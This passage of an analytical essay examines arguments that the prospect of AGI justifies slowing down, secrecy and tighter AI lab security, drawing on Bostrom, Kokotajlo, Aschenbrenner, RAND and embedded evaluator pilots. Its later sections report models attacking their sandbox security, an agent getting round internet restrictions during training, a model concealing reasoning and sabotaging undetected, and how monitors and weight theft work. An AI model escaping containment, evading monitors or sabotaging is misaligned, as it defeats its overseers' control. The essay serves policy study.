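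In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence, but argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. And if the technology is that powerful, losing control of it would be catastrophic for the winner too.

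Axios called the choice facing AI companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Suppose two countries each assign a value of 4 to racing while the other slows down, 3 to both slowing down, 1 to both racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. Each does better by racing if the other slows down (4 rather than 3) and if the other races (1 rather than 0). Both therefore race and end up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

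Now suppose that a country that races has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 from slowing down together. Each country therefore wants to slow down if it trusts the other to do so, but it still prefers to race if the other races, since even a small chance of a good result is better than 0. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In this example, slowing down together becomes better than racing alone once the chance of losing control exceeds 25%, so people who disagree about that chance may recommend opposite policies even if they agree about everything else.

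Trust also requires a way to check what the other side is doing. This is why the July 2026 signatories asked for tools before a slowdown, and why Amodei made putting evaluators inside companies the first step of his plan. The checks available between countries are much weaker. Amodei welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other, but neither country can use it to detect a training run that the other wants to hide.

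### What people would do with more time

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because a slowdown helps only if people can use the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 far more informative, and believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

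That is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but preparation includes much more. In 2023, lawyers could have drafted rules for inspections, and engineers could have started developing ways to verify how companies use their chips. The signatories of July 2026 complained that the world still lacked such tools. If these tools take years to build, waiting until models became interesting to study used up time that a pause or an earlier start could have saved.

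A small example from Anthropic suggests that even a short delay can be useful. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and moved more staff to security and monitoring. The Straits Times reports that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. The number does not show how serious the issues were, or how many the staff would have found anyway.

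Longer delays give rivals time to catch up if they keep going. Suppose an American company produces three much stronger models a year and each 60-to-90-day wait holds up its research for its full length. The company would lose about six to nine months every year, roughly the whole American lead that Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2025. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers could continue with older models. Amodei proposes combining limits at home with strict controls on chip exports to China and better protection against theft. That might preserve the lead, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to see the slowdown as another way of winning the race, which would make his third step harder.

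People also disagree about who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Industry-wide limits could protect the leading company from its competitors. This gives Amodei a possible motive, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger. He has himself written that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

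## How AGI is used to argue for secrecy

A company that expects AGI to be dangerous has a reason to stop explaining how it builds its models. A published method helps careful researchers, but it also helps hurried rivals and hostile governments, and nobody can take it back. While AI is weak, mistakes do little harm and everyone gains from shared science. According to the argument for secrecy, the possible harm grows as AGI approaches and eventually outweighs those gains, so companies should publish less.

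The effect of secrecy depends on what other builders lack. If they need only the method, withholding it stops them. If they lack computing power, the method would not have helped them much, and if they would discover it themselves in three months, secrecy delays them by only three months. The argument for secrecy also requires someone to judge how near AGI is. Different definitions of AGI can put its arrival years apart, and in practice the company that wants to keep the secret decides when AGI is near enough to justify secrecy.

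### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the benefits and drawbacks of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading AI companies published much of their research. He favoured openness in the short term, because code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy and sharing them lets more people use them. For the longer term he considered the control problem, which is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who have such AI to use it for the common good.

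Bostrom argues that the main drawback of publication is a closer race between developers. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front and the leader cannot pause without being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a nine-month lead could do that work and still finish first. If publication had cut the lead to three months, it would finish three months behind. A developer could also fall behind by using a safety method that makes its AI slower or weaker.

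A larger field of rivals is also more likely to include someone reckless. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two rivals and 88% with twenty.

One argument against secrecy is that openness lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom suggests that safety research may gain more from their help than other AI research does. Developers soon find out if their AI doesn't work, but they can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than about the product.

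Openness might also stop a small group from monopolising AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that many people feared concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Bostrom took this benefit seriously but doubted that openness would always spread power. If the last step to superintelligence is a single clever idea, shared knowledge could let a tiny group find it and take control. And if attack is easier than defence, a world with many independent owners of powerful AI could be very dangerous. He judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative on balance for someone who mainly wants to prevent an existential catastrophe.

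Bostrom did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret, because his answer depends on what they would share.

| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Faster research and wider use | A race too close for anyone to pause | Good at first, possibly harmful near advanced AI |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | More people can find and fix flaws | Revealing other technical secrets | Good |
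| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Trust between competitors | None that he stresses | Generally good |

He also considered a policy of starting open and closing later. Anything published long before AGI would probably have spread by the time it mattered, so early openness has little downside. But a developer that can close at any time has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was a main reason to want openness.

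### OpenAI's retreat from publishing

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open within weeks of launching the organisation. On 2 January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, emailed the others about an essay on a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, that questioned whether AI research should be open. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open".

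OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company, and pointed out that Musk had replied "Yup". In the same email, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, not that the company had to share the science. The main text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation there. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* gives the rest, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's early openness therefore also served its own interests. Bostrom had noticed the same incentive, since researchers like to work where they can publish and build a reputation.

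In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and make it more important to share work on safety, policy and standards. The charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

The first well-known test of secrecy came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy in August, so OpenAI's decision delayed public access by only about six months. GPT-2 was far from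 AGI, but OpenAI described the decision as an experiment in how to handle more powerful models later.

OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI also said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

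By September 2026 OpenAI no longer needed to explain such omissions. Its launch post for GPT-6 Astra did not describe the model's architecture. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that rates AI developers' openness, had already scored the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data. OpenAI said only that the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models included material from the public internet and from partners, and contributions from users and its own trainers and researchers.

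OpenAI has followed the other half of the charter's forecast more closely. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. These reports can embarrass the company and do little to help anyone copy its products. A firm that used safety purely as an excuse for secrecy would have had little reason to publish them, unless it hoped to win trust.

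### Models that stay inside the company

Frontier labs now also have models stronger than any they sell. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Several developers let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed the companies' approval to include confidential facts in the public one.

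Holding back a finished model can be prudent, since it gives the developer time to find dangerous abilities and add safeguards before millions of people get access. But the developer may already be using the model internally to write code and run experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued that companies have strong reasons to use their best systems internally first, and perhaps only internally. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a company that can automate their work gains a large advantage in a race to AGI, and secrecy hides that advantage from competitors and regulators.

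Apollo Research was most concerned that a misaligned system helping to develop AI could tamper with its successors before outsiders knew it existed, and that even if the system did exactly what its owners wanted, they could use it to gain enormous power without anyone noticing. Keeping a method secret makes it harder for outsiders to build AGI, but if the owners of a working system keep it secret, outsiders will also find it harder to object to how they use it.

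### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued against training AGI in secret in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He used a demanding definition of AGI: a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed, and predicted that they would hide AGI for longer while using it to build a stronger system.

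In that case, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with more speculation and fewer calculations, because there are no known laws for predicting what goals a trained system will have.

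He also thinks secrecy would tempt well-meaning leaders. They could ask their AI to help them seize control of a government, or they might only ask how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made, and end up clinging to power to avoid it. He predicts that a company would tell the president the secret early, because a president who already knew it would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

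Kokotajlo once held the opposite view, for much the same reason as Bostrom. He feared that openness would intensify the race and that the winner would be someone who cut corners. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn about a secret American project through spying. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was hidden from Congress.

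His proposed compromise would keep model weights away from terrorists while letting the public know what the best systems can do. Companies would publish their internal models' test scores and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems.

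The argument from spying is weaker for American competitors, which probably spy on each other less than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. They could learn from a surprising score that a goal is within reach, and their investors could then decide to pay for the attempt. Ten thousand users could also learn something about how a model works, even if the company watched them closely. Kokotajlo accepts that openness has such drawbacks and says he is not confident in his conclusions.

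Although he and Bostrom reach different conclusions, neither wants developers to publish everything as they get close to AGI, and both want outsiders to help with safety. They differ most over whether a company should announce that it has reached a milestone. If competitors are already racing at full speed, the announcement does little harm and warns everyone else. But if they would otherwise have held back, it could prompt them to speed up and remove the leader's chance to pause.

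### Assessors inside the labs

If a company says that a model is too risky to describe, outsiders usually cannot check the claim, because the evidence is secret as well. The company may also gain from exaggerating the danger, because doing so makes the model seem more powerful. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking a company's claim that a secret model is safe.

Testing before release solves part of this problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside groups have examined early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend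 on the company's conduct, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, which assessors cannot check if they see only the model.

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of their access are a compromise between secrecy and public scrutiny.

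Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms on which Transluce staff review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can study at least one model that exists only inside the company and read models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

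The most important restriction on the pilot is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, the systems that most worry Apollo Research and Kokotajlo. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee therefore gets information that management might prefer to withhold, but voters and legislators cannot tell whether it acts on that information.

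In a longer assignment, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. For example, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

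Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary pilots but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise.

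Some limits on publication are reasonable, because a full report might reveal a training method or a flaw that attackers could use immediately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as security researchers commonly allow for software flaws. A short delay protects users and, unlike a redaction, does not risk hiding the problem permanently.

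Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of the company, but the study's estimate of how much research had sped up still raised concern about self-improving AI and led to calls for new regulation. Without assessors inside the company, the public would probably have had only Anthropic's own account.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that giving assessors access may achieve little if they have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that assessors test a developer's specific safety claims. If a company claimed that its monitors covered every internal use of a model, an assessor would look for a use the monitors missed. The public could then learn whether the claim was true while the company kept its training methods secret.

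### Telling safety from commercial motives

Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons to keep the same information secret. A training method that halves costs, for example, is valuable to competitors and would also help a reckless developer build a dangerous model sooner. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to tell which reason mattered more to a company's leaders. They can more easily check whether safety would require the secrecy, by asking what the company withholds, from whom, and whether an independent party sees it.

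Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold weights, training methods or instructions for a weapon, but a poor reason to hide a failed safety test or the existence of a powerful model. A company that fears misuse can still share sensitive material with vetted researchers or regulators, so refusing to show it to anyone looks more like ordinary commercial secrecy. An independent assessor can say whether the hidden evidence supports the company's public claims.

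| Case | What OpenAI withheld | From whom | What independent parties could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The largest model, for almost nine months | The general public | Several research groups had early access to the full model |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Architecture, size, data and training methods | The public and competitors | Outside testers could use the model, and OpenAI planned to share more details with third parties |
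| Transluce's pilot, 2026 | Results on internal-only models | The public | Transluce sees selected material, and a board committee gets its full findings |

OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 is easiest to justify on these questions. The danger was probably overstated, but OpenAI withheld only what it thought people would misuse, let outsiders study it, and ended the restriction when the feared harm did not appear. The secrecy around GPT-4 is harder to justify on safety grounds alone. Publishing its training methods might have helped a careless developer, but a general description of its data sources would have been much less useful for building a dangerous model, and could have exposed OpenAI to complaints from copyright holders.

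The pilot gives outsiders a view of models the public cannot see, but OpenAI still chooses most of what those outsiders examine. A company could give satisfactory answers to all three questions on paper by showing assessors only its most reassuring evidence. Transluce's right to publish a list of refused requests is therefore valuable even if OpenAI redacts much of the report. OpenAI could easily defend withholding model weights, but it would need a much better explanation for withholding records of a model's misbehaviour.

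## How AGI is used to argue for tighter lab security

Withholding a training method from publication achieves little if a spy can copy it from the company's servers. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, so a thief who copies it gets the result without paying for the research. People who want tighter security argue that AGI would bring so much economic and military power that foreign governments would make stealing it a top priority. They conclude that if a company's model weights and training methods amount to AGI, or soon will, an ordinary software firm's defences are inadequate and the company needs protection closer to that of a nuclear weapons programme.

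### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI could arrive within three or four years, and complained that companies claiming to build it measured their security against "random tech startups". He thought Google probably had the best security of any lab. Yet according to a US indictment, a Google employee took AI code by pasting it into Apple's note-taking program, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading them to a private account.

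Aschenbrenner treated model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical advances behind a model, as separate problems. He did not think stealing GPT-4's weights would help China much, but he was far more worried about a future model that could do AI research by itself. He argued that a government that stole such a model just before an intelligence explosion could start its own, however far behind it had been, and that neither country would then have time for safety work.

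Algorithmic secrets need protection earlier than the model that uses them, because companies discover them years before they finish it. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after four years a rival without the lab's methods would need about a hundred times as many chips to keep up. But this assumes that the rival discovers nothing for itself. If it makes the same discoveries a year later, it would need only about three times as many.

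Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists then made a mistake in their own measurements, had nothing to check them against, and turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb project. The story is better evidence for withholding results than for guarding them, since nobody had tried to steal Fermi's figures. The Manhattan Project did have guards and secret sites, but Soviet spies still got in.

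Aschenbrenner wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence and accept constant monitoring. He doubted that companies could manage this alone. A security expert had told him that even after an urgent private effort to improve security, China could probably still steal the model weights if that were its highest priority. The expert said that only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10%.

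Critics dispute both the forecast and the framing. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the framing helps to create the danger, an objection similar to Ó hÉigeartaigh's about talk of a Chinese race. This objection applies more to racing than to guarding model weights, because keeping a model away from terrorist groups protects China as well as the United States.

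Aschenbrenner also predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right, because competent spies leave few traces and Chinese companies could have found the same methods themselves.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and its framework does not depend on a definition of AGI. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. Attackers could exploit software flaws, steal passwords, bribe or blackmail employees, get a spy hired, compromise a supplier, pick up signals that leak from hardware, or break in with guns. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.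 Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

The variety matters because a strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't stop the others. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of success in each of the nine categories. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 37%. If the company makes one category perfectly secure and ignores the rest, the chance falls only to 34%.

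RAND matched five levels of security to five kinds of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Encrypted weights, more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
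| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

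One of the level 4 measures limits how fast data can leave the hardware that runs the model. A frontier model takes up terabytes, while the text it produces is tiny. Copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes almost four months, but the model can still send users more than 10,000 words every second. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and likely to get in the way of legitimate work.

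The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed most about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to give no more than a few dozen people access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

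The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, has since set out to give American labs the option of level 5 security within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* later provided a first standard for data centres at that level.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to training methods and identifies 44 routes of attack. A spy can learn some methods from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent their theft. The paper mainly recommends compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people or computers hold a complete method. At the highest security levels, staff might also have to accept limits on travel, remote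 work and communication.

### What the labs did

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) adopts part of the argument, predicting that the company's adversaries will become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as AGI gets closer. OpenAI raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, hired a firm to stage realistic attacks on its systems, and used its own AI to detect intruders. Any large software company might take the same measures, and the post does not specify what level of security AGI would require.

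OpenAI tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarised reporting by the Financial Times. The company introduced "information tenting", under which only staff formally admitted to a project could discuss it or see its files. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees outside the project could not join conversations about it in shared offices, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI moved sensitive projects to isolated, offline computers.

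These restrictions would not have prevented the event that reportedly accelerated them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation requires only access to a product's output, so a company has to look for it among its customers. Dividing staff into closed groups instead protects against an employee taking a method to a competitor.

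Labs also began to tie security to what their models could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stricter safeguards as models reach set thresholds of dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. That level's security measures were meant to stop criminals and similar attackers, but not the most capable states.

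Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework had security levels from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner interpreted these to mean that a lab would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. He reported that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0.

### What AGI adds to a capability threshold

A policy that names a dangerous capability can be applied without deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but it tracks more specific abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that was superhuman at hacking and poor at everything else could still require the strictest safeguards. Aschenbrenner's worst case likewise depends only on skill at AI research.

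Generality still affects who will try to steal a model. A system that only finds software flaws would interest intelligence agencies and criminals. One that could also design weapons, run factories and plan campaigns would be worth a much larger operation to steal. A capability threshold measures the harm a thief could do with a model, but a company also has to estimate how much effort a thief would make, which depends partly on the breadth of the model's abilities.

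The prospect of AGI can also justify starting security work early. On 7 August 2026, about four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Four weeks is enough time to restrict access and add monitoring, but RAND warned that some of the measures needed for level 5 could take years. A company that waits for a test result before starting them will therefore be too late, so companies need to act on a forecast. A forecast about hacking ability alone, such as "Our models will probably be able to break into well-defended systems within two years", supports the same preparations and is easier to check than one about AGI.

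AGI matters more in arguments about protecting training methods, because nobody can test a method for dangerous abilities. A method's value to a thief depends on the models it will eventually make possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore leave companies to decide which methods deserve protection. A company that expects its current research to lead to AGI within a few years will guard far more of that research than a company that expects slower progress, even if their current models are equally capable.

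### From keeping thieves out to keeping models in

OpenAI's framework sets a capability threshold for a "critical" rating, which a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Astra was the first model to receive the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page.

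OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers full access to Astra's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. The restrictions followed from the hacking tests, so Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" two days later did not affect them.

By then the company was also trying to contain its own models. Traditional security is designed to stop outsiders and disloyal employees, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a model could be the intruder and could do damage without stealing any weights. OpenAI now says that criminals could use a model like Astra, or that the model could take harmful actions nobody had authorised. Aschenbrenner had briefly anticipated the danger from the model itself in 2024, when he called security the first line of defence against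 misaligned AI.

Some measures help against both thieves and models, but many do not.

| Measure | Against a thief | Against a model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Removes the easiest route for copying weights | Keeps the model away from outside systems |
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying terabytes very slow | Little help, as a harmful program may be only a few kilobytes |
| Encrypted weights | Makes a stolen file useless without the key | Little help while the model is running |
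| Staff vetting | May reveal a spy | No help |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Helps only if the thief works through the model | May reveal an attempt to break out |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It strengthened the closed environments where models run code, and redesigned its networks so that no single failure would give a model access to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

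The company then tested whether Astra would try to escape. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left the surrounding security systems open to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests that imitated the original exercise, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when testers told it to.

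Later in September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). In October it decided to give frontier models no internet access at all during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). This is cruder than the earlier controls, which tried to separate safe connections from unsafe ones, but it leaves a skilled hacker much less to exploit.

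Isolation is hardest to maintain once a model is on sale, because customers want agents that can browse the web and use their files. For released models, OpenAI relies on training, filters and the same kind of monitoring it uses internally. It also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Human staff could not review so much activity, but security will then depend on whether the defending models can be trusted.

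### The costs of tighter security

Security takes time and money. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay. Aschenbrenner replies to this kind of objection that American research at 90% of its former speed gives the United States a greater advantage than research at full speed that rivals steal immediately. Few cases are so extreme, but the same reasoning applies to smaller thefts. A 10% slowdown sets a lab back about five weeks a year, which is worth accepting in a race if it prevents thefts that would save a rival more time than that.

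A single company may still refuse to accept the delay, since it would bear all of it while its competitors share the benefit to the country. Nevo similarly argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security, although companies have strong reasons to protect their inventions.

Tighter security can also burden employees. The upper levels of RAND's framework involve integrity tests and programmes to detect disloyal staff, and Aschenbrenner would also reduce employees' freedom to leave. Defenders of such measures can point to the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentioned in autumn 2026. The experts whom RAND consulted also generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Some protection is possible without watching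 people more closely. For example, if researchers can use the weights only through software that prevents copying, a lab can let more of them work with a model and worry less about each one.

The same controls can discourage whistleblowing. Employees who know only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous, and those who do may fear being accused of leaking. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to an outside expert, and they deny wrongdoing. Outsiders cannot judge the case without seeing the information, but the dismissals may make other employees more cautious whoever is right.

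A lab could reduce this problem by giving staff a protected way to raise concerns with a cleared outsider, who could examine the evidence without publishing it. OpenAI's embedded assessors do not fully serve this purpose, because the company limits their contact with employees. A lab can also report failed safety tests to its whole staff while still restricting access to the training method.

Outside researchers also lose access, and need OpenAI's permission to study Astra's hacking abilities or use them to repair software. The company warned that its safeguards could also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this might include tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI replied that it would widen access for defenders and adjust the safeguards as it learned more. A temporary restriction of this kind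 is easier to defend than a permanent one, because a company can relax it but cannot recall an attack tool once criminals have used it.

The highest levels of security would also bring labs closer to the state, since companies would need government help to vet staff and track foreign spies. That help gives officials influence over the technology. For example, The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* describes a request made over security concerns. A lab that relies on intelligence agencies to keep foreign spies out would find it hard to resist those agencies if they wanted the model. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker in its analysis, and warns that security will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

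However, a government can set security standards without running the AI project itself. A later RAND study drew lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where officials check and enforce security rules. Inspectors could likewise test AI companies' defences without running their laboratories or controlling their models. That would probably be enough for the lower security levels. At level 5, a company might need staff with security clearances and the same protection as top secret intelligence, which would make it much harder to limit the government's involvement.

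## Does the focus on AGI distort research priorities?

The pursuit of AGI affects what researchers study and what companies publish and protect. Critics have two separate complaints about its effect on research priorities. One is that AGI is a bad goal for AI research, because it draws talent and computing power away from better-defined and more useful projects. The other is that fear of AGI distracts people who study AI's risks from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography.

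Someone can agree that nobody should be trying to build AGI now without accepting the complaint that worrying about it is a distraction. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity.

### Six traps for AI research

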